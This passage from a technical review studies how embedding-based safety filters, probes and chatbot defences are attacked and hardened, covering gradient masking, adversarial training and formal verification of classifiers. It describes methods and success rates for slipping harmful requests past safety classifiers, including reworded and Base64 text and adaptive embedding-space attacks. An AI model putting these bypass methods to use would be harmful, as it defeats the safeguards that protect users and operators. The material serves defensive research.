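Li and colleagues describe attacks that need only the classifier's scores or final labels, and these work on trees. For models with a non-differentiable part, Athalye and colleagues run the real model forwards but compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of that part. They tried this on a defence that encodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, and its accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the 50% its developers had reported to 0%. To attack a forest, a tester could train a small neural network to imitate its scores, use that network's gradient, and check every result on the forest itself.

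Random layers mask the gradient differently. Suppose a filter sets each coordinate of the embedding to zero with probability one half, with a new random draw for every message, and then applies a linear classifier. A single gradient is zero for about half the coordinates, so FGSM moves only the others and achieves about half its possible effect on the average score. If the tester averages ten gradients, each with its own random draw, the chance that a given coordinate is set to zero in all ten is 1 in 1,024, and the signed step achieves nearly its full effect.

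Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of an image classifier. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%. Any test of a filter that adds random noise to its embeddings needs the same averaging.

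Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of a masked gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or an unlimited one doesn't reach 100%.

These checks take unusually little compute for a classifier on a frozen sentence embedding, since the tester computes each embedding once and can then score many thousands of perturbed copies. They also catch mistakes in code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a published defence whose reported accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, which should have raised suspicion. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

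### Models that learn to resist one step

A model can also develop a masked gradient during training. In adversarial training with FGSM, the model learns to classify perturbed inputs correctly. It can do this by becoming robust, or by changing its loss surface so that the signed step doesn't cause a misclassification.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the second outcome catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. A network trained on plain FGSM steps was 85.18% accurate on ordinary photographs but 0.00% accurate under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. When they began each training step from a random point within the budget, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.01%. With random starts but a step twice the budget, it fell back to 0.00%.

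An overfitted network can produce a curve like the one in the one-coordinate example. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested such a network with FGSM at many step sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, so the larger perturbation did less damage. They also note that an overfitted network can be more accurate on FGSM inputs than on unperturbed ones.

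Ordinary training records show little sign of the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so the single-step gradient no longer pointed towards the network's errors. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the straight path from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights.

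PGD can also miss the collapse if it is too weak, even when it takes several steps. Pan found that the collapsed network's accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under three steps of 2/255.

Catastrophic overfitting can't occur in a logistic regression trained on fixed, unscaled embeddings, because the signed step finds the worst-case perturbation of a linear model's input. It could occur in a neural classifier on top of the encoder, or in a language model trained with signed steps on its token embeddings, as in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*. Starting from a pretrained model may reduce the risk. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a pretrained image model stayed stable under FGSM training with ε below 16 when only small added modules were trainable, while a network trained from scratch collapsed at ε = 8. It is unknown whether this holds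 for text encoders, but a strong PGD test after training would show whether a particular model had overfitted in this way.

### What a sound evaluation reports

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who claims robustness to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. By default, the attacker should know everything about the defence except secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. An embedding-based filter should therefore be tested against an attacker who has the classifier's weights, even if the operator keeps them private. Evaluators should also state whether the attacker can submit vectors or only text.

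Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets are artificial, but consider it almost certain that a model that fails under them will also fail under more realistic attacks. Their argument is reasonable for images, where an attacker can often set the pixels. It is less certain for sentence embeddings, because much of an FGSM step may lie in directions that no rewording can produce.

Testers should specify the perturbation budget by reporting ε, the norm, the number of coordinates, the layer, and whether they rescaled the perturbed vectors. It also helps to give the angle by which the perturbation turns a typical embedding and, for comparison, the angle between the embeddings of paraphrases.

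The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss often levels off after a few iterations and that the result depends heavily on the step size. They combined four attacks that need no tuning, one of which uses no gradients, and ran them on more than 50 published image models. Nearly every model's accuracy was lower than originally reported, and 13 models fell short by more than 10 points. One of the four attacks divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so it can't be applied unchanged to a classifier with only two classes.

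When testers run several attacks, they should combine the results text by text. If two attacks each fool a filter on 30 of 100 harmful texts, with 10 texts in common, the filter looks 70% robust against either attack alone, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 50 texts. Testers should also design at least one attack for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defences, in most cases by constructing a new loss function on which gradient descent could succeed.

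A robustness figure means little without the filter's accuracy on ordinary texts, because a filter that blocks everything never misses a harmful message, whatever the perturbation. Missed harmful texts and false alarms also need separate figures, at the threshold the operator uses. Furniturewala and Zubiaga give a combined success rate for Jigsaw, so readers can't tell how often each error occurs.

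With a linear classifier, lowering the logit threshold by ε‖w‖₁ makes the filter robust at that ε on every harmful text it currently catches. For the hypothetical classifier with 384 weights of size 0.5, an ε of 0.01 requires lowering the threshold by 1.92, from −1.1 to about −3.0, which lowers the probability cutoff from 0.25 to 0.05. The filter would then also block the harmless question about opening a locked door, which has a logit of −2.2.

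## Does adversarial training on perturbed embeddings help?

Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. With text, this often makes a model slightly more accurate on ordinary messages. It can also protect against the kind of perturbation used in training, but less of that protection carries over to edited or reworded messages. Lowering a filter's threshold also makes it more robust and doesn't change the classifier's weights, but it causes more false alarms.

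### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model, x is an embedding, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to withstand it. For a neural network, the inner maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, so developers approximate it with one gradient step or with PGD.

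One update goes as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of a batch of labelled texts.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding.
3. Move each embedding by a step that raises its loss.
4. Hold the moved embeddings fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower the loss.

Harmful text A from the four-coordinate example has the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and a logit of 0.5. The classifier's weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and its constant is −0.5. A signed step of 0.2 moves the embedding to x′ = (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, −0.3), where the logit is −0.3 and the probability of harm is 0.43. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds (1 − 0.43) · x′ to the weights and 0.57 to the constant. The new weights are (2.17, −0.60, 0.67, −0.67). Text A now has a logit of 1.53, and no perturbation within the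 budget can lower it below 0.71, so the filter blocks the text under every such perturbation.

An ordinary update on the unperturbed text would also have made text A safe at this budget, with a worst logit of 0.38. But it would have increased the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, by 0.38, compared with 0.11 for the adversarial update. This difference matters over many updates because ‖w‖₁ determines how far a signed step can shift any text's logit. Harmless texts in the batch move the weights and the constant in the opposite direction, which stops the classifier from labeling every text harmful.

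For a linear classifier on unscaled embeddings, the worst perturbation is known exactly, so the developer can skip the attack. Adversarial training then means minimising

log(1 + exp(−(z − ε‖w‖₁))) for harmful texts

log(1 + exp(z + ε‖w‖₁)) for harmless texts

where z is the ordinary logit. This favours coordinates in which harmful and harmless texts differ by a lot. Suppose the two groups differ by 0.2 on average in one coordinate and by 0.005 in each of 383 others. With ε = 0.01, an attacker who moves both groups towards each other can close a gap of 0.02. That leaves most of the large difference but more than reverses each small one. Ordinary training would use all 384 coordinates, because the small differences add up to useful evidence. Adversarial training shifts the weight towards the large one, which makes the classifier more robust but may make it less accurate on ordinary texts.

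### A method for better accuracy

Miyato and colleagues wanted to use adversarial training to classify ordinary text more accurately. They knew of no earlier work that had used it to improve a text model. They trained a recurrent network, which reads word embeddings in order, and added the loss on perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss. They computed each perturbation with a single gradient step, L2-normalised over the whole text.

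Standardising the word embeddings prevents the network from making the perturbations negligible by enlarging the embeddings and shrinking the next layer's weights to match. On its own, standardising barely changed the error rate on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, which was 7.39% with it and 7.33% without.

Miyato and colleagues also used virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and trains the model to give the same output as it did without the perturbation. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when there is no perturbation, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. The method therefore adds a tiny random vector to the embeddings, computes the gradient there, and takes a step of length ε in that gradient's direction.

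The table shows error rates on unperturbed test texts. All the networks started from the same kind of pretrained language model.

| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| News articles (RCV1) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Short review snippets (Rotten Tomatoes) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
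| Wikipedia pages (DBpedia) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

Adversarial training on perturbed embeddings gives modest but fairly consistent gains. On IMDB, virtual adversarial training removed a fifth of the errors. Training with random noise instead of the computed perturbations lowered the error rate only to 7.20% with labelled reviews alone, or to 6.78% with unlabelled reviews added.

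The exception is Rotten Tomatoes, where virtual adversarial training alone made the network worse. Training used fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets but almost 8 million unlabelled reviews, and Miyato and colleagues suggest that it favoured stable predictions over correct ones. A classifier that gives every input the same score, for example, is perfectly stable but useless. The same problem could affect a safety filter, since operators tend to have many unlabelled messages and few labelled jailbreaks.

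Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", presumably because the two words occur in similar sentences. It was nineteenth after adversarial training, so a small movement in the embedding space was less likely to reverse a review's meaning.

Miyato and colleagues say they don't intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. The assumption about access holds for people who can only type messages, but not for customers who submit vectors. Even against those customers, protection learned from a small dataset might not last. Results on test reviews showed that the network trained only on labelled examples eventually began to overfit the task of resisting perturbations too.

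### Several steps per update

Zhu and colleagues also studied accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. Their method, FreeLB, makes multi-step training more efficient. In PGD training, the developer computes several gradients to find a perturbation and then another to update the weights. But each pass through the network can produce both kinds of gradient, so FreeLB keeps the weight gradients from all the steps and averages them for a single update. The network therefore learns from several perturbed versions of each text with no more computation than PGD training.

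Li and Qiu built their token-aware method, TAVAT, on FreeLB. They compared BERT models trained normally, with FreeLB (in their own runs) and with TAVAT. Accuracy on IMDB was 95.0%, 95.4% and 95.7%, respectively. The gains were much larger on RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy was 63.5%, 70.0% and 74.0%. On RTE's hidden test set, the published scores were 66.4%, 70.1% and 71.0%, so TAVAT beat FreeLB by only about one point.

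Part of the gain may come from better starting embeddings. Li and Qiu added the perturbations that TAVAT had learned for each token to BERT's original token embeddings, then trained the model in the ordinary way. Accuracy on RTE rose from 63.5% to 72.0%. Perturbations learned on two unrelated tasks raised it to 69.0% and 70.0%.

Li and Qiu found that the same model was still easy to fool with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, guided by the classifier's scores. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 13.6% after ordinary training and 15.8% after TAVAT. However, the attack on the TAVAT model needed 2,093 queries per review instead of 1,134 and changed 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. TAVAT might therefore help more than the accuracy suggests if an operator limits repeated queries or a reader notices clumsy wording. But this is a single test, and its 98.9% accuracy on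 unaltered reviews doesn't match the 95.7% that the paper reports elsewhere.

### Does the protection carry over to reworded text?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*. A semantic parser turns a question into a formal query that a database can answer. The researchers altered questions in six ways, including adding or removing minor words, replacing important ones, translating a question into another language and back, and reordering it. For the changes more likely to alter a question's meaning, three paid workers compared each new question with the original, and the researchers kept it only if at least two judged that the meaning was the same.

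Training on word embeddings perturbed in one step or with PGD hardly improved the parser's accuracy on these questions, except on one small dataset about job listings. Training on reworded questions helped on all three datasets, even though nobody had checked the meaning of those training questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that gradient-based perturbations don't capture the changes that rewording makes.

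Training on reworded questions had an advantage in this comparison because the same six methods produced both the training and test examples. It might help less with unfamiliar kinds of rewording. Still, the result agrees with *HotFlip*'s test of a news classifier, where training on real character changes reduced the attack's success much more than training on perturbed embeddings did.

The embedding gap is a likely reason, since a model can learn to handle vectors that no text produces and still learn nothing about paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues instead train on regions built from rewordings. This also makes it easier to prove that a classifier is correct throughout a region.

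### What the classifier can't repair

With a frozen encoder, adversarial training can change only the small classifier, often called the head. The head's only input is the sentence embedding, so if the encoder gives a harmful and a harmless message the same embedding, no training can make the head score them differently.

Messages whose embeddings are merely close together cause a similar problem. Suppose the developer wants the right answer at every point within a distance r of each embedding. If the embeddings of a harmful and a harmless text are less than 2r apart, some vectors lie within r of both, and the head would have to classify those vectors as both harmful and harmless. A signed step of 0.01 in each of 768 coordinates has an L2 length of about 0.28. If r is 0.28, no head can be robust on both texts when their embeddings are less than about 32° apart. "How do I open my locked door?"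 and "How do I open my neighbour's locked door?" share almost all their words, and an encoder could easily place them closer than that.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two probes on the same language model, one reading an early layer and the other a middle layer, and shows how much a probe's performance depends on the vectors it receives. On harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark, the middle-layer probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.933 and the early-layer probe 0.643. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart, with a ROC-AUC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting topics. Adversarial training might make such a probe more stable, but it would still mainly detect topics.

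Even the better probe failed against an attacker who adapted to the defence. It blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but almost none of 300 attacked ones. Representing ordinary text better is therefore not enough if attackers can still find text that the encoder places among harmless messages.

Retraining the head wouldn't fix Reflex-Guard's weakness on Base64 text either. The head could learn to flag everything that looks like Base64, but it couldn't reliably separate harmful Base64 messages from harmless ones.

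### Hardening the encoder

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained the encoder itself. They worked on CLIP, a family of models that embed images and captions in the same space. Some developers use CLIP to filter datasets and detect explicit images. The method, called LEAF, trains the text encoder to keep a caption's embedding in place when its characters change:

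min over θ of the sum of [ max over S′ of ‖f_original(S) − f_θ(S′)‖² ]

S is a caption, S′ is a version with at most k changed characters, and f_original is the encoder before this training. The method needs no category labels. Because it is meant to preserve the original embeddings of unaltered text, a classifier that already uses them should need little or no retraining.

The training attack perturbs the text rather than a vector. For each caption, it tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. The attack took about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 or 118 seconds for two versions of an older attack. In a short comparison, training with it produced almost the same robustness as training with the older attack.

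Abad Rocamora and colleagues adversarially trained a text encoder on 80,000 captions and tested it on AG News, without training it on the news categories. When an attacker could change one character, the training raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.2%. Accuracy on unaltered stories fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Changing one character still lowered the adversarially trained encoder's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 34 for the original. Two larger encoders gained 13 and 16 points under attack. With four characters changed, the original encoder's accuracy fell almost to zero. The adversarially trained encoder was more accurate than the original at every number of changes tested.

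In a separate comparison, training on random character changes alone produced a 9.9-point improvement, about half the 18.7 points from the full attack. Random noise on embeddings had helped less in Miyato and colleagues' experiments. This may be because a random typo moves an embedding in a direction that typos can produce, whereas most random vectors point in directions that no change to the text would produce.

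Hardening an encoder can also teach it to ignore real differences. Changing one letter turns "comb" into "bomb", and if an encoder learned to give both the same embedding, a safety classifier using that embedding couldn't tell them apart. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reduced this problem by forbidding changes that create new English words. The model's accuracy at recognising ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without that rule, but only to 72.6% with it.

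The hardened embeddings were also easier to turn back into text. A search for the original caption recovered 46.4% of its words, up from 34.4%. Operators who store embeddings would therefore gain robustness but lose some privacy.

It is unclear how well a hardened encoder would protect a safety filter against more thorough rewording. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested character changes but not word replacements, because replacements often alter a text's meaning. Hardening the encoder does not protect against customers or intruders who change a sentence embedding after the encoder has produced it, because it leaves the classifier's decision boundary unchanged.

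### Training inside a language model

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, apply a related idea to chatbots rather than filters. Their method, LIRA, trains a language model to represent a harmful instruction the same way as a similar one that leads to a safe answer. For example, a disguised request should produce nearly the same internal vectors as the plain request, which the model already refuses. LIRA blocks the weight updates that would come directly from the response token positions, so training focuses on how the model represents the instruction.

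An adversarial version, AdLIRA, divides the model's layers into thirds. Training first adjusts the middle third so that harmful instructions lead to safe answers. It then freezes those layers and adjusts the first third to find new internal representations that still produce harmful answers. The two phases alternate, and a penalty keeps the model's behaviour on harmless instructions close to the original. Unlike PGD, the second phase has no budget ε, and it changes weights that all texts share instead of finding a separate perturbation for each.

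Easley and Farquhar avoid norm budgets because they doubt that distance between internal vectors is a good guide to behaviour. In some of their models, vectors that led to completely different outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.99, while vectors that led to identical harmful outputs could have a similarity near 0 or −1. However, they had partly trained these models to have this property, so the example shows that distance can be misleading but not how often it is.

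The defences were tested with two gradient-based attacks. One had to produce real tokens, and the other could change every coordinate of the token embeddings, subject to a restriction explained below. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. "Circuit breakers" is an earlier defence that pushes the internal vectors of harmful requests away from their original directions.

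| Model | Attack | Original model | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Real tokens | 57.1% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Embeddings | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Embeddings | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Embeddings | 86.9% | 52.3% | 18.1% | 9.6% |

The embedding results depend on a restriction that prevented the attack from making very fine adjustments. Easley and Farquhar report that without this restriction, embedding-space attacks essentially always succeeded against every method they tested. The successful perturbations barely changed the embeddings' length or direction, so a norm budget would have done little to separate strong attacks from weak ones.

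The restriction also makes the scores harder to interpret because it ignores very small gradient values. A defence that only shrank the gradients would score well even if harmful embeddings remained nearby, so the embedding results can't be used to distinguish real robustness from gradient masking.

The result for real tokens is stronger evidence of protection against people who can only submit text. Human raters who didn't know which defence they were judging decided whether each attack had succeeded. But Easley and Farquhar left out paraphrasing, arguing that successful paraphrases usually made the answers less useful to the attacker. The omission matters for anyone who wants to apply the idea to a filter, because the requests that got past Reflex-Guard were reworded ones. The method also doesn't protect against people who can retrain the model.

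### Safety classifiers and probes

Few studies appear to train a safety classifier on perturbed sentence embeddings and then attack it. The Bengali hate-speech detector and the phishing filter mentioned earlier use adversarial training, but they perturb the token embeddings of whole language models. Recent work on safety probes and chatbots has mostly taken other approaches.

Cunningham and colleagues used conversations in which people deliberately try to break the system. They compared their classifiers only on conversations from people whose attempts were not in the training data. Their linear probe, which reads vectors from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with a small classifier could be more robust than using that classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Training on real attacks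 avoids the embedding gap because every example is a text that somebody could send, but it covers only the kinds of attack that people have thought to try.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that uses harmfulness probes to fine-tune the language model and keeps updating the probes during training. The model's answers stayed relatively harmless under GCG suffixes and under an attack that writes the start of the model's answer. According to the paper, though, neither attack was adapted to the defence, so the results can't establish that the model is secure.

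*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a more demanding test, training a small attacking model against each combination of language model and defence. The paper reports that its training method reduced the attackers' success. These attackers did not seem to transfer easily to other models, so a defence tested only with attacks built for a different target could appear much stronger than it is.

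### Costs and choice of budget

Single-step adversarial training needs about twice as many passes through the network as ordinary training, and PGD training with K steps needs about K + 1 times as many. The extra computation is a serious problem for a large encoder, but not for a small classifier on frozen embeddings, because the developer computes each embedding only once. Single-step training is faster than PGD training but can cause catastrophic overfitting in a nonlinear model, so it is worthwhile only if the trained model passes a strong PGD test.

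The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy is hard to predict. Huang and colleagues found that single-step training raised one parser's accuracy on flight-booking questions from 73.9% to 81.0% and lowered another's from 86.2% to 79.8%. AdLIRA lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.2 percentage points, but it lowered the smaller Gemma 2 2B's score by 5.9 points. The smaller model also refused 3.1% of harmless requests after training, compared with none before.

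Developers should measure false alarms on harmless texts from several sources. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe flagged 1.8% of the harmless texts used to set its threshold but 26% of harmless prompts from a benchmark. A developer who checked only texts like those used to set the threshold could miss an increase in false alarms after adversarial training.

A developer can limit the increase by perturbing only the harmful training texts, because few attackers want their harmless messages blocked. The head then has to classify the whole region around each harmful embedding correctly, but only the exact embedding of each harmless text. With an L2 budget of 0.28, the embeddings of a harmful and a harmless text would need to be at least 16° apart instead of 32°.

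The right perturbation budget depends on the purpose of the training. Miyato and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on unperturbed validation texts, which makes sense for improving ordinary performance but doesn't show how much an attacker could change. For a safety filter, a developer could set the budget to cover most paraphrases of harmful requests. If many harmless messages lie within that distance of harmful ones, a larger budget will mainly cause more false alarms, and the developer needs a better encoder.

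## Can a classifier be proved to hold for every rewording of a sentence?

Nobody can yet prove that a classifier holds for every rewording of a sentence, because there is no complete list of rewordings to check. Formal verification can prove that a small classifier gives the right answer at every point in a chosen region of embedding space, which covers any rewording whose embedding falls inside that region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can't guarantee this, because its search can miss errors.

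### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and the class that the network should assign to every input in that region. It searches the region for an input that the network would classify differently. If it proves that none exists, it has verified the region.

The region is usually a box, which sets a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ for each coordinate. For logistic regression, one short calculation is enough. Each coordinate contributes least to the logit at one end of its range, so the lowest logit in the box is

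z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every vector in the box. For a cube that extends ε either way from x along each coordinate, the formula gives z − ε‖w‖₁, the same lowest score that a signed step of size ε reaches.

A neural network takes more work. Suppose one has two inputs, two hidden neurons and a single logit:

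h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25

ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The filter blocks a text if z is zero or more. In the box, x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4.

Interval bound propagation calculates each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs. Here h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lowest z therefore appears to be 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the method can't verify the box.

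However, no vector in the box produces that value, because it would require h₁ to be 0.6, which happens only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ to be 0.4, which happens only when x₁ is 0.6. Since x₁ − x₂ never drops below zero in this box, z simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.25, and its true minimum is 0.15. The network therefore blocks every vector in the box, and the method failed to prove this only because it treated the two neurons as independent.

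Cutting the box in half at x₁ = 0.5 solves the problem, because the same calculation then gives a lower bound of 0.05 in each half. Branch-and-bound verifiers make such cuts repeatedly, often splitting on whether a neuron's input is above or below zero. Another solution is to use zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that record how several neurons depend on the same input, which would give the exact minimum in this example.

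An incomplete verifier either proves that a region is safe or returns "unknown". A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that the region is safe or finds a counterexample, but it can run out of time. With either type, an unverified region may still be safe.

### Why the proof starts at the embedding

Ideally, a proof would start from the text. In 2019, Jia and colleagues did this for word substitutions, using a method that Casadio and colleagues survey. Jia's team computed bounds that cover every combination of allowed substitutes. If ten words in a message each have five substitutes, the bounds cover 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the message. But the networks had only around 100,000 parameters, and the guarantee doesn't cover rewordings that use other words or a different sentence structure.

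Encoders are too large for most of these methods. Casadio and colleagues estimate that the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while the base version of BERT has about 110 million. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to enclose a network's possible outputs and notes that exact verification is often computationally infeasible.

In *ANTONIO*, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the encoder as fixed and verify only the classifier that takes its output. Their software library, also called ANTONIO, generates rewordings, embeds them, draws regions around them, trains classifiers and passes the results to a verifier.

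Casadio and colleagues used it on the chatbot questions and medical queries mentioned earlier. Some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, so a filter has to recognise when someone asks. Of the 6,800 sentences in the R-U-A-Robot dataset, they counted the 2,720 clear questions about identity and the 680 ambiguous sentences as positive examples, and the other 3,400 as negative. The medical dataset has 1,417 medical and 1,500 other queries from Reddit, and the task is to recognise medical questions that a chatbot perhaps shouldn't answer.

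The main encoder was a version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters. ANTONIO reduces the encoder's 384 output coordinates to the 30 combinations along which the sentences vary most. The classifier has a layer of 128 neurons followed by two outputs, with about 4,200 parameters in total. Without robust training, it correctly classified 93.6% of the robot test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones.

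### Small regions and large ones

The simplest region is a cube around each positive training sentence. Casadio and colleagues measured verifiability, the share of these cubes they could verify. They call the share of rewordings inside the cubes, described earlier, generalisability. The table uses ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

| Region | Robot: regions verified | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: regions verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
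|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| One box around all positive sentences | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

A small cube is easy to verify because the classifier's output hardly changes inside it, but it contains almost no sentences other than the one at its centre. A larger cube contains more rewordings but is also more likely to cross the decision boundary or make the verifier's approximations too imprecise for a proof. Casadio and colleagues shrank the single large box until it excluded all negative training sentences, but it still failed verification. They also grouped the sentences into up to 250 clusters and drew a box around each, but ERAN verified at most about 4% of these boxes.

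The budgets aren't directly comparable with those for full sentence embeddings, because a cube here has only 30 dimensions. For ε = 0.05, its corners are ε√30 ≈ 0.27 from the centre, about the length of a signed step of 0.01 in each of 768 coordinates.

### Boxes around rewordings

Rewording a sentence moves its embedding much further in some directions than in others, but a cube extends equally far in every direction. Casadio and colleagues therefore built regions from the rewordings themselves. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they made six variants by changes such as deleting a word, repeating one or altering the tense. They then embedded all seven sentences and used the lowest and highest value of each coordinate as the bounds of a box.

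The tightest region without dents or gaps is the convex hull, the shape an elastic skin would form around the points. Computing it in 30 dimensions is impractical because the running time grows roughly as the number of points to the power of 15. A box is far looser. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so nearly all of a 30-dimensional box lies outside the flat space that contains them.

Rotating the axes to follow the data makes the boxes tighter. For example, four embeddings in a plane might lie at (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.25). An ordinary box around them measures 0.4 by 0.4 and includes the corner (0.1, 0.5), far from all four points. Rotating the axes by 45° gives a box measuring 0.57 by 0.14, with half the area. In 30 dimensions, the reductions along each axis multiply. Casadio and colleagues compute the rotation with singular value decomposition, a standard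 way of finding the directions in which data vary most. They rotated all their regions, including the cubes, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from rotation alone.

They then compared the boxes with cubes of ε = 0.05, this time using Marabou, a complete verifier. For the robot questions, the boxes around word edits had about the same average volume as the cubes. Marabou verified 11.7% of the boxes and 1.8% of the cubes, and the boxes contained 47.7% of the rewordings, compared with 38.5% for the cubes. For the medical queries, they built boxes from sentences rewritten by Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce variants. Marabou verified 61.6% of these boxes and 38.0% of the cubes, while the boxes contained 28.7% of the rewordings and the cubes 28.5%.

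These containment figures include boxes that Marabou couldn't verify. Although 47.7% of the robot rewordings fell inside a word-edit box, Marabou verified fewer than one in eight of those boxes. The results may differ between the two tasks because the robot dataset includes negatives, such as "Are you a liar", that closely resemble the positives.

### PGD inside the boxes

Better training can make more of the boxes verifiable. Casadio and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives. Data augmentation adds the rewordings to the training set. Standard PGD trains on the worst points it finds in cubes of ε = 0.05. Their own method runs PGD inside the boxes instead:

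xᵢ ← the value in [lᵢ, uᵢ] nearest to xᵢ + γᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to coordinate i, and γᵢ is the step size for that coordinate. Separate step sizes let the search cover a box that is wide in some directions and narrow in others.

The table gives the share of boxes that Marabou verified. In the second and fourth columns of results, the training used the same type of rewording as the boxes in that row.

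| Boxes tested | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | PGD in cubes | PGD in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, character edits | 4.9% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Robot, word edits | 11.7% | 11.3% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| Medical, character edits | 64.0% | 37.1% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Medical, Polyjuice | 61.6% | 38.2% | 66.2% | 82.2% |

Data augmentation usually made the classifier harder to verify, even though its accuracy on test sentences stayed above 93%. Augmentation trains the classifier on a few more points, but not on the space between them. Both forms of PGD made the classifier easier to verify in every row, and test accuracy stayed between 92% and 95%.

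Casadio and colleagues conclude that the boxes' information about meaning was the key to success, but their results support a weaker claim. Standard PGD accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four sets of boxes, and on one of them it did slightly better than PGD in boxes. With ERAN as the verifier, standard PGD was also slightly better on the Polyjuice boxes, at 59.8% against 57.4%. Knowing the type of rewording in advance seems to help, but mostly when the verifier is precise enough to show the difference.

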